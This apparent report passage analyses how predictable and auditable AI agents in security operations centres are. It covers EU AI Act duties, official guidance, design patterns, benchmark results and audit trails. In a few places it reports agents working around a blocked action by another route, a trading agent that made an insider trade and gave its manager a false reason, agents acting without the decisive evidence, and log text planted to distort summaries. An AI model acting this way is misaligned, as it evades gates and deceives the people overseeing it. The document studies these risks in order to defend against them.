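| Finance server, ransomware spreading, 30-minute wait | $100,000 | $600,000 | 14% |

Requiring records from two sensors may be too cautious for the laptop at night, but it seems about right during the day, when an analyst is at the next desk. The ransomware row is harder to settle, because requiring approval could do far more harm than isolating a server by mistake. The company could pay for faster on-call cover, or approve in advance a narrow exception for servers whose files are already being encrypted.

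I would not put much weight on the exact thresholds. The formula requires the real probability of an attack, and an agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute unless the team has tested its calibration. An intruder who learns that weak evidence is enough to isolate a laptop could also trigger isolations to keep staff from working, though the limit of three laptops an hour restricts the damage.

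### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest of any law to requiring predictability, and its main duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 12 requires them to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations that use the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and interrupt the system, and Article 26 requires the organizations that use it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

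These articles require keeping logs for at least six months, but they set no minimum accuracy, maximum error rate or number of reruns. A provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. For most systems already in use by then, the duties will apply only after a significant change in design. A SOC that replaces its agent's model every few months can't rely on that exemption, since a replacement might count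 as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Most SOC agents will probably fall outside the high-risk class. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but the explanatory text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. On this basis, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a system that monitors an energy grid's networks for intrusions.

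The Commission's example covers a system that only alerts security staff and operates independently of the technology that controls the grid. It doesn't resolve the harder case of an agent that can disconnect a pump controller. That agent's purpose may be solely cybersecurity, but the 2026 amendment defines a safety component to include a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety.

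Recital 55 also doesn't fully settle whether an agent is high-risk on other grounds. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document that treated AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk under the product rules. An agent that also rates employees as possible insider threats might come under the employment entry in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

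The high-risk duties very likely won't apply to an agent that investigates logins to an ordinary company's finance server. The company still has to follow laws on personal data and incident reporting, whichever tools its SOC uses.

### What official guidance recommends

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published joint guidance that is not legally binding but is stricter than the AI Act about what agents should do. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. The operator or designer, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When the situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and escalate.

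Several of its other recommendations could go directly into a SOC's deployment requirement. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a human should review any request to delete logs. Operators should increase an agent's autonomy in stages, keep an earlier working version to return to, and set triggers that automatically reduce the agent's permissions after unexpected behavior.

The example requirement follows most of this advice, but it lets an agent isolate laptops without approval, which is debatable. A SOC could reasonably call this low-risk because of the exclusions and the hourly limit. A stricter reader could argue that cutting off an employee's computer is never low-risk, and that the agent should only make recommendations.

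The guidance contains no numerical thresholds. It warns that existing evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation nearly impossible. If that is right, a universal pass mark would be premature, but a SOC still has to set a numerical threshold for its own agent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also publishes guidance that is voluntary for private companies. Its incident-response guide, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), follows the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. These include containing incidents, recording the actions taken during an investigation, and preserving the integrity of those records. They do not include an acceptable error rate for automated containment.

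NIST's work on AI offers more help with testing. Pan and colleagues describe two parts of it. The AI Risk Management Framework covers governance, context, measurement and risk management. TEVV-Athlon, a 2026 draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), proposes that a team state its objectives, build an evaluation for its own setting, take the measurements and then question the resulting evidence. A SOC could use this method to write and test the laptop requirement, but would have to set the 1% limit itself.

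Rabanser and colleagues cite a numerical standard from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. None of these official texts sets a comparable figure for SOC agents, so a team that writes 1% into its requirement should record the costs and alert volumes it used to choose that figure. If the company later doubles its number of laptops, the next manager can use that record to work out whether 1% is still acceptable.

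## Which designs make an agent's actions more consistent?

Deployment requirements limit what an agent may do, and the agent's design determines how many of those limits ordinary code can enforce. At one extreme, a playbook determines every action and a language model only describes the result. At the other, the model makes all the decisions, and the SOC tries to make them more consistent with repeated runs or a second opinion.

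| Design | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Playbook, with a model that only writes summaries | The same event triggers the same actions | The summary misleads the analyst |
| Typed tool calls | Every call has valid arguments | The agent makes the wrong valid call |
| Action gate | No action breaks the gate's rules | The verdict behind a permitted action is wrong |
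| Majority voting | Nothing on any single alert | Most runs are wrong |
| Separate review | Every verdict gets a second look | The reviewer sees the same incomplete evidence |
| Stricter evidence before dismissal | No alert closes without the required checks, if code enforces them | The agent misreads what it found |

### Playbooks that leave only the writing to a model

For the finance login, a playbook could check the travel calendar and page the on-call analyst if it finds no booking. A model would then summarize the case. The summary's wording could vary without changing what the playbook does, but a bad summary might still lead the analyst to dismiss the alert. Pandey and Bhujang found that text planted in the logs can also distort a summary, so the analyst should see the original records too.

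For familiar alerts, a language model may add little beyond written text. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) compared fixed rules with a process that always called a local language model. On alert types that the rules covered, the model made the process much slower without improving validity scores, and software checks had to intervene on all of its output. The paper recommends rules as the default for such alerts and suggests that models may still help with unfamiliar alerts or fragmented evidence. The tests used laboratory scenarios with neatly structured evidence, which favors rules.

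### Typed tool calls

In a typed tool call, software checks that the request's arguments fit a definition. An isolation tool might accept only a machine identifier from the inventory and a duration of 15, 30 or 60 minutes. It would reject a request to isolate "the accountant's computer" but accept a valid identifier for the wrong laptop.

Types are just as useful for tool results. If a tool returns blank text both when it finds nothing and when the SIEM times out, an agent may mistake a timeout for a clean history. Separate labels for "no records" and "search failed" prevent this mistake.

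*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* tests a workflow with constrained searches. The model chooses from a menu of prewritten queries and may add one of its own. Ordinary code sets the time window, caps the number of rows and rejects any query that could change the data. Four models each investigated one alert 100 times with logs from an attack and 100 times with harmless logs. Given only an overview of the logs, none ever labeled the attack malicious. With the workflow, they did so in 81% to 100% of runs.

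The workflow made Gemma more accurate but less consistent. Without it, Gemma called everything benign in every run. With it, Gemma called the attack malicious in 81 runs, uncertain in 15 and benign in four, and it called the harmless logs benign in 52 and uncertain in 48. Two of its runs would now disagree about 32% of the time on the attack and 50% on the harmless logs. That is a good trade, because consistently missing the attack was worthless. GPT-5-mini was perfectly consistent in both settings, but with the workflow it called the harmless logs "uncertain" all 100 times, which would send every one of them to an analyst.

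### What an action gate can and cannot fix

An action gate must hold the credentials for the containment tools, or the agent could bypass it. If the agent proposes isolating the finance server, the gate looks up the machine, identifies it as a server and sends the request to a human. It might allow a request to isolate an office laptop that meets the conditions in the deployment requirement, and block a request for a machine that isn't in the inventory.

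The gate limits which actions the agent can take, but it doesn't correct the verdicts behind them. Suppose the agent wrongly blames the accountant's laptop in three runs out of ten. If the gate permits laptop isolations, the accountant loses use of it in those three runs. If the gate requires approval, an analyst gets three mistaken requests instead. Requiring approval is much better, but the agent's verdicts are just as inconsistent, and a hurried analyst may approve the requests anyway.

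Wrong closures are harder to stop, because closing an alert is usually permitted and has no dangerous target to check. A gate can block closure of the finance alert until the tool records contain a successful calendar lookup, but it can't verify that the agent understood the calendar.

### Letting code run the investigation

Ordinary code can control the searches as well as the final action. In *HESP*, Liu and Wang (2026) tested a program that chooses each search and can decide when the investigation ends. It starts by assigning equal probabilities to nine possible causes of an alert, including "other". After each search, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, using a table of how likely each search result is under each cause. The table was built from trial runs with known causes.

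To choose the next search, it calculates how much each available search a should reduce its uncertainty:

EIG(a) = H(p) − Σ P(o | a) × H(p after result o)

EIG stands for expected information gain. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the causes, and P(o | a) is the chance that search a returns result o. The program divides each search's expected gain by its cost and runs the search with the highest ratio.

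In one test, the alert reported failed logins and web errors, and the real cause was an administration page open to the internet. Each possible cause started with a probability of 11.1%. The traffic sources and web requests looked normal, which left three causes at 32.7% each. The program then checked the page's settings, found no login requirement and raised that cause to 96.6%. It ends an investigation once a cause reaches 80% and current evidence supports it, so it stopped. At each of the three steps, the language model in this test, Llama 3.1 8B, had proposed reading the login log.

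When that model decided when to stop, it never gave a verdict because it chose another search in all 3,389 of its decisions. When the program chose the searches and could stop, 91.7% of the model's runs ended in a correct verdict backed by evidence specific to the cause. The program achieved the same rate without a language model.

That result seems bad for the model but rather good for predictability. When the program controlled both the searches and the stopping, four of the five models scored exactly 91.7%, so a SOC with this design might see little change when a provider retires its model. But the design also left less room for the models' judgment. When the program chose the searches and the models decided when to stop, two larger models got every case right because they waited for confirming evidence.

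Liu and Wang can guarantee that the system runs only approved, read-only searches and that every accepted verdict cites current evidence. They say they can't guarantee that the verdict is correct, because that also depends on the tables. When language models wrote the tables under the same rules, the success rate fell to between 7% and 38%.

The test environment had only 24 tasks and was nearly deterministic. It also returned labels such as "normal" instead of raw log lines, so the agent didn't have to turn log lines into labels, which is what a SOC most needs a language model to do.

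### Three votes on one alert

Majority voting runs the agent several times and takes the most common verdict. If each run is right with probability p and the runs are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.9, this is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972. For p = 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
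|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

Voting makes an agent's more common answer even more common, whether or not it is correct. On an alert that the agent gets right only 10% of the time, two separate majority votes, each over three runs, would agree about 95% of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer. An operator who measured only consistency would mistake this for good performance.

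Taking the majority verdict of several runs helps on attacks the agent usually catches and hurts on those it usually misses, so the effects can nearly cancel out across a queue of alerts. If an agent has a 90% chance of catching each attack in half of its attack alerts and a 40% chance in the other half, a single run catches 65% of attacks on average, while a majority of three catches 66.2% and uses three times the compute. The runs may also fail together if session logs arrive late or an intruder has planted a convincing false explanation, because all three rely on the same evidence.

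A team that cares most about missed attacks could escalate an alert if *any* of three runs does. An attack that a single run catches 40% of the time would then reach an analyst 78.4% of the time. But a harmless alert with a 10% chance of escalation on each run would be escalated 27.1% of the time.

### ALERT-BENCH

The best evidence on how these designs perform at triage comes from ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark built by Tsegai and colleagues. It replays four days of logs from a simulated company into a working SIEM. An agent receives one alert, decides what to search for, and then dismisses or escalates the alert. The sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to an attack.

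All five methods in the October 2026 study used GPT-4.1, in a version from April 2025, with the same search tools.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls and gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five calls, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
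| Self-Consistency | Takes the majority verdict of three ReAct investigations | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from other totals in the paper. The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and used the least computation, about 5,000 tokens per alert compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification.

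Voting missed six more attacks than a single ReAct investigation. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the voting runs used a higher temperature, so this doesn't prove that voting caused the extra misses. Still, a majority vote would be expected to improve detection little when the agent catches only about half of all attacks.

Only 32 of the 225 attacks were caught by all five methods, and 26 were missed by all five. Whether the other 167 were caught depended on which method investigated. If the SOC had escalated every alert that at least one method escalated, it would have caught 199 attacks (88.4%) but also escalated 143 harmless alerts.

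Tsegai and colleagues ran each method only once per alert, so this disagreement doesn't show how consistent each method is across reruns. Some of the 167 verdicts may differ because the methods differ, and others might have changed if the same method had run again. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reran two models on incident-analysis tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and found fairly low variation on most types of task.

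GPT-4.1 is also old by now, and newer models would probably miss fewer of these attacks, but they still seem to have trouble looking beyond what they are shown. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 leading models on compromised cloud machines. The models reliably found problems that alerts had exposed but struggled to find silent intrusions, and none fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten test systems.

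### Empty searches and second thoughts

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Part of this gap could arise because some attacks are harder both to search for and to recognize. Empty searches also can't explain every miss, since 391 of the 602 misses across the five methods came after a search that returned records.

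An operator might never notice that an agent dismisses alerts when it finds no records, because most alerts are harmless and the dismissal is usually correct. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks, so these dismissals were right 82% of the time.

Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes and making 79 correct answers wrong. In 74 of those 95 cases, it reinterpreted the records it already had without retrieving new ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong. Most of the errors Self-Refine introduced were escalations of harmless alerts, while most of those Chain-of-Verification introduced were dismissals of real attacks.

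The five methods also made roughly as many tool calls before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five retrieved fewer records before closing.

### How AIDA investigates

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to address these three problems. It divides an investigation among one piece of ordinary code and three roles played by a language model:

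1. The Strategist, a model, reads the alert and requests a search, such as the user's earlier logins.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary code, checks the request, runs the search and records the result. It labels empty searches and failed searches differently.
3. After at most five requests, the Strategist must commit to a verdict, cite the records that support it and state its confidence.
4. The Adversary, also a model, sees the verdict and the records but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for unsupported claims, contrary evidence and missing checks.
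5. The Judge, another model role, weighs the verdict and the challenge against the records. It closes or escalates the alert, or names the missing evidence and starts another round, up to a maximum of three.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity before it can escalate an alert. It can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing the alert. Every step goes into a ledger that the agents can add to but not overwrite, which also makes the investigation easier to audit.

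One alert was for a successful email login from inside the company. The Strategist found seven logins to that account in three minutes, decided that a script must be responsible, and called the activity an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

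AIDA missed seven attacks in the 1,247 alerts, or 3.1% of all attacks. It escalated 18.4% of alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. The extra work for analysts is almost entirely justified, because 18.0% of the alerts were attacks and only 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were harmless. But real queues contain far fewer attacks. With the same error rates and one attack per 1,000 alerts, analysts would see about 12 harmless escalations for every real attack escalated.

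AIDA cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds per alert. It made an average of 4.8 tool calls before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation, so the stricter rule changed how it investigated. But the rule is only an instruction to the models. Code enforces the order of the steps and the format of the answers, but it doesn't stop the Judge from accepting weak evidence. To guarantee that the rule is followed, a SOC would have to put the required checks into a gate.

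### Which parts of AIDA matter?

Tsegai and colleagues removed AIDA's roles one at a time and tested each version on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks. The counts below are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

| Version | Attacks missed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, Adversary decides | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
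| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth as many tokens. Separate review did reduce false alarms. On the full sample, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly stopping the escalation of a harmless alert. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. No investigation with GPT-4.1 went beyond the first round, so the option to ask for more evidence did not affect the result.

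The only statistically clear effect in the table is that results got worse when the Adversary made the final decision, so an agent whose job is to find fault should probably not also make that decision. The test was too small to show whether the Adversary is worth having.

Most of the improvement in catching attacks must therefore come from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions are to treat a missed attack as worse than a false alarm, to try other search terms when it finds little, not to assume an alert is benign because supporting records are missing, and to escalate if the alert itself contains traces of an attack tool. The study doesn't separate the effect of these instructions from that of AIDA's structure, and the instructions alone would be far easier to adopt.

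That last instruction suits this sample especially well. Nearly all the attack alerts came from website scans, which often leave traces of an attack tool. AIDA missed three of those 220 alerts, but four of the five from other kinds of attack. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, a login with a stolen password leaves no trace of an attack tool in the alert, so a SOC shouldn't expect the overall 3.1% miss rate on alerts like the one from the finance server.

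On a second replayed attack, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two harmless ones. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found nothing beyond the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed with the Strategist's verdict because they had only the same incomplete evidence.

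The choice of model mattered more than any of the roles. The F1 scores below reflect both missed attacks and false alarms.

| Model running AIDA | F1 score | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.656 | 75.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.717 | 61.1% |
| Gemma4 31B | 0.777 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.952 | 92.6% |

Model size was a poor predictor of performance, since the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed one with 120 billion. Qwen also had the same totals as GPT-4.1 but reached a different verdict on two alerts. Extra rounds helped some models and hurt others. With them, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 verdicts but changed 33 correct ones to incorrect. A SOC that adopts AIDA's structure still has to run the full update test when it changes the model.

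AIDA also ran only once per alert, so this study doesn't measure how often it would reverse itself. It made 19 errors in 1,247 alerts, so two runs with similar error rates could disagree on at most about 3% of similar alerts. That limit applies to the average over this sample, and AIDA could be much less consistent on a particular alert.

### A claim of zero variance

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reports "zero quality variance" when three agents share the work, and concludes that such a system is ready for production. The agents are three successive calls to TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters. The first call diagnoses the problem, the second plans a fix and the third assesses the risks. Drammeh compared this with a single call that did all three jobs.

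All the tests used one incident, an IT failure rather than an attack. Version 2.4.0 of a login service caused errors, and the right response was to go back to version 2.3.0 and check the database connections. Each design ran 116 times at temperature 0.7. The three-agent design scored 0.692 every time, while the single call averaged 0.403.

The score is

Q = 0.4V + 0.3S + 0.3R

where V is the share of proposed actions that are technically possible, S is how specific they are and R is how correct they are. Software assigns S by looking for text patterns such as version numbers and command names. For R, it counts how many words of the model answer appear in each proposed action, then puts the result into one of five bands.

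These bands are so wide that an action with a serious mistake can get the same score as the right one. In the paper's example of a good response, the first action is "Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 using kubectl rollout undo". It contains four of the nine words in the model answer, or 44%, which falls in the 30% to 49% band. If the action named v2.4.0, the faulty version, it would be useless, but it would still contain three of the nine words, or 33%, which is in the same band. The text patterns would also still match a version number and a command, so the score would not change.

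The 116 identical scores show that the plans had similar features on average, but not that they proposed the same commands or that the commands would have worked. The scores would also be identical if the surrounding software had inserted fixed text into every plan. The published prompts leave some doubt about this, because only the risk assessor, which runs after the planner, is given the version number 2.3.0. The planner may have guessed the number, or the printed prompts may be incomplete. Comparing the commands and targets in the raw plans would test consistency far better than comparing their scores.

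The single call also varied little by this measure. Its published mean and standard deviation are consistent with 113 of 115 runs scoring exactly 0.400 and two scoring about 0.57. (Drammeh excluded one run that took 67 minutes.) If so, what the paper treats as inconsistency comes from two runs that scored higher than the rest.

Drammeh acknowledges that he used a single scenario and that no human experts checked the scores, but he expects the zero variance to persist with larger models because he attributes it to the structure. The AIDA results give good reason to doubt that a structure carries over so easily. Even if all 116 plans were correct, the failure rate on that one incident could still be as high as about 2.6% by the 3/n rule, and the test does not measure performance on other incidents.

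## Can an agent adapt and still be audited?

Typed calls, gates and required checks all narrow what an agent can do. If a SOC tightened them until the agent behaved like a playbook, the agent would be easy to audit, but it would lose its main advantage over a playbook, the ability to investigate an attack nobody planned for.

### The case for fixed behavior

Before a playbook runs, people can review it in a way that an agent's instructions don't allow. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that security staff, engineers, developers and legal or compliance experts all help set up automated responses. For the finance login, a lawyer can read "disable the account and open a ticket" and object before any accountant loses access.

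A playbook is just as useful afterwards. If the accountant complains, an engineer can run the same version on the stored login record, get the same result and point to the line that caused the action. Nobody then has to trust the software's own explanation of what it did. A company that has to answer to a customer or a court may value this more than a few extra correct verdicts.

### The case for letting the agent adapt

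Intruders can use attacks that a playbook wasn't written for. Many use a company's own administration tools instead of malware, a method called "living off the land", which the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes as difficult to detect. A playbook that searches for known malware would find none. An agent could notice that the accountant's account had started a remote administration tool, check who normally uses that tool, and then look at the machines it connected to.

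Fixed rules also go out of date. The same guidance says that these platforms need continual tuning and warns that staff may take a blank report from a failed query as a sign that nothing happened. If the company replaces its remote-access service in June, the playbook its lawyers approved in January may start disabling the wrong accounts, even though its code is unchanged and its behavior is still perfectly repeatable.

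### Fix the action and let the investigation vary

A sensible compromise is to let the agent choose its searches while ordinary code determines which actions it may take and what evidence each action requires. When investigating the finance login, the agent could start with the travel calendar or the session logs and run four searches or fourteen, but it couldn't disable the account until the required records existed.

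*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives an example of why matching decisions aren't enough. Khatchadourian ran agents repeatedly on simulated financial tasks. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Some of the differences were only in the order of calls or a repeated lookup, but on 44% of cases the runs used different sets of tools. In one case, a trade record with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that escalates to a human. A SOC could accept the different lookups, but it shouldn't accept an agent that escalates the same case in only one of three runs.

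Code should check the evidence because agents don't always wait for it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software in six simulated lines of work. The agents were good at assessing a proposed action, but did worse when they had to investigate and then act. They sometimes acted even when the researchers had withheld the decisive evidence, and a conflicting claim from the requester affected them more than missing evidence did. In a SOC, an agent like this might disable the accountant's login even though the session logs never arrived.

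*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a trading system in which the agent states its intended order in a fixed format, ordinary code checks it, and a one-time token then authorizes only that order. In tests, the system rejected all 36 unauthorized actions and accepted all eight valid ones. A SOC could issue a similar token for isolating one named laptop, so that the agent couldn't use the same approval to isolate the finance server.

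Under this compromise, a new kind of attack may leave none of the evidence the rules require, so the agent can only escalate it and wait. This is usually right, since a human should look at something nobody has seen before, but it is slow if ransomware is already spreading.

### Reconstructing, reproducing and judging

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people responsible for them. The required contents of the record depend on how the auditor wants to use it.

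| Aim of the audit | Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | What did the agent see and do, and in what order? | The alert; every tool call with its inputs, full result and time; failed calls and retries; any past cases it retrieved; the final action and its target |
| Reproduce | Would the same inputs lead to the same action again? | All of the above, plus the versions of the model, prompt, tools and serving software, and the settings that the software actually sent |
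| Judge | Did the action follow the rules, and did the evidence support it? | The rules in force at the time; the gate's decision and its reason; who approved the action and what they saw; a link from each claim to the record behind it |

Few systems keep all of this. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* checked studies of trading agents for five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between an order and its intent, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three.

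Records can also contain errors that are hard to spot later. Khatchadourian reports several in his own logs. They list the temperature as zero for the Claude models, although the requests had left that setting out. When the software couldn't find a decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs don't show where it did so. On the task with the negative price, the default was "quarantine", so the three matching decisions could have been three failures to read the answer. In the logs for cases where the decision changed between runs, the software also replaced the tool results with empty lists, which an auditor could easily mistake for searches that found nothing.

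If the agent consults past cases, the audit record should include the text of each retrieved case as well as its reference number. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, points out that without a record of what the agent retrieved, an auditor can inspect only what the memory contains now. If an analyst has since corrected the old case that led the agent to close the finance alert, the auditor can no longer see what caused the mistake.

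The same applies to logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests a starting point of at least a year for security and administrative logs, and 90 days for logs that only provide context. A travel booking or an address assignment might well count as context, yet it could be the only fact that justified closing the alert. Copying the agent's search results into the decision record would preserve that fact. Legal duties to keep logs, where they apply, may not cover it.

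### What a rerun can reproduce

An auditor can rerun a decision in several ways, depending on what they want to learn. Suppose the agent isolated the accountant's laptop in June, and the auditor reviews that decision in September.

If the agent searches the live SIEM again, both the evidence and the model's choices may have changed, so the auditor learns very little from a different result. If the auditor instead supplies the stored evidence from June and lets the model choose again, any difference must come from the model or the software around it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, calls rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later "a new experiment". The experiment is still useful, because if the agent isolates the laptop in two runs out of 20, June's decision was probably unusual.

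The auditor can also replay the model's recorded responses. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores each response under a fingerprint of the entire request, including the instructions, model name and tool definitions. During a replay, the software returns a stored response only if the new request has the same fingerprint. The replay gives the same result every time only because the model never runs. It can show that the gate received a request to isolate the laptop and allowed it, but not whether the model would make that request again.

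Such a replay also depends on a complete recording. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires a record of every response, tool result and scheduling decision that affected the run. It also requires the same starting state and code, and predictable behavior from everything except the model and outside services. The replay software must check that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the recorded response.

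### Missing fields and missing attempts

An auditor judges an action by comparing the record with the rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows for three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or nobody can tell. The third occurs whenever the record lacks a field that the rule depends on. For example, if a SOC requires human approval before anyone isolates a server, but its logs have no approval field, an auditor can't tell from the logs whether the agent complied, no matter how many entries they contain.

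A log of completed actions can also hide the steps that led to them. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text, tries again and gets a human's approval. A log that shows only the sent email can't reveal whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the rule. Likewise, an agent might ask to isolate the finance server, be refused by the gate, and then ask to disable the account the server uses to make payments. The second request could stop payments just as effectively, and an analyst who hasn't seen the first may approve it.

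Complete records are long and hard to read. *LEDGER* (2026) observes that a list of events can show what happened without showing which events matter for a particular conclusion. A reviewer checking the claim "the address belongs to a known attacker" wants to go straight to the search that produced it. If the agent must attach a record number to every factual claim, ordinary code can at least check that the record exists and mentions the address.

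The team also has to protect the record from changes. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can edit the log unnoticed. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. A hash-chained log adds to each entry a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. At the highest level, a digital signature lets an outsider check the log without trusting the SOC's own systems. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is too short to justify leaving these steps out.

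The append-only ledger that Tsegai and colleagues designed for AIDA is a good example of a record that can be used to reconstruct a decision. It stores the alert, the search results, each proposed verdict, the challenge to it and the final decision, in order. If a later round changes the verdict, the earlier one stays in the ledger. The ledger also labels empty and failed searches differently, so an auditor can tell them apart.

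The ledger would need additions to support a full audit. Its published description doesn't mention model and prompt versions or human approvals, and AIDA has no containment actions for a gate to allow or block. The software also shortens each search result to the fields needed for the investigation. This helps the model, but an auditor checking whether the agent overlooked something needs the full result.

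### Why the agent's explanation is not proof

An agent can explain any of its actions in fluent English, and reviewers often read that explanation first. But a model generates an explanation the same way as any other text, and it may not describe what caused the action. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites an experiment in which a trading agent made an insider trade and then gave its manager a false reason for it, so an audit that relied on the agent's report would have accepted the trade.

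An explanation can also be wrong without any sign of deception. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests explanations by changing the input. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, giving the wrong range for the numbers the code would produce. The variable names "max" and "min" had misled the model, though the mistake looked like bad arithmetic. When the variables were renamed "a" and "b", which left the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

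A SOC can use the same method. Suppose the agent reports that it escalated the finance login because of the foreign country. The team can change the country to the accountant's own throughout the stored case, then run the original and edited versions 30 times each. If the agent escalates both equally often, the country wasn't decisive. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at roughly $1 to $2. The test shows what generally affects the agent's verdict on this case, but it can't prove what happened inside the model during the original run.

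Auditors shouldn't yet rely on interpretability tools, which are meant to explain a model's decisions, partly by reading its internal activity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend these tools, but Karvonen and colleagues found that three of them didn't help an AI predict whether a change to the prompt would change another model's behavior. The AI did no better with the tools than with only the transcript. The main tests used two fairly small open-weight models, so the tools may work better on others.

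Human explanations have similar limits. The SOC analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues studied often reached the right verdict without identifying the actual cause of the alert. Auditors deal with this by asking whether the evidence available at the time justified the decision, and they can do the same for an agent. They don't need to know how the analyst or agent reached the decision. The true cause of an agent's decision matters more to the operator, who needs it to predict how the agent will handle the next login.

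### Does predictability help attackers?

An intruder who knows how an agent behaves can look for what it ignores. If the agent always closes alerts for logins through a certain remote-access service, the intruder can try a few harmless logins that way, see that nothing happens, and then use the same route for the attack. Someone who obtained the agent's instructions wouldn't have to experiment. Banstola, Irving and colleagues built an agent for a university SOC and decided not to publish its prompts in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). The prompts show which sources the agent consults, what evidence is enough and when it gives up, so an attacker could use them to find the SOC's blind spots.

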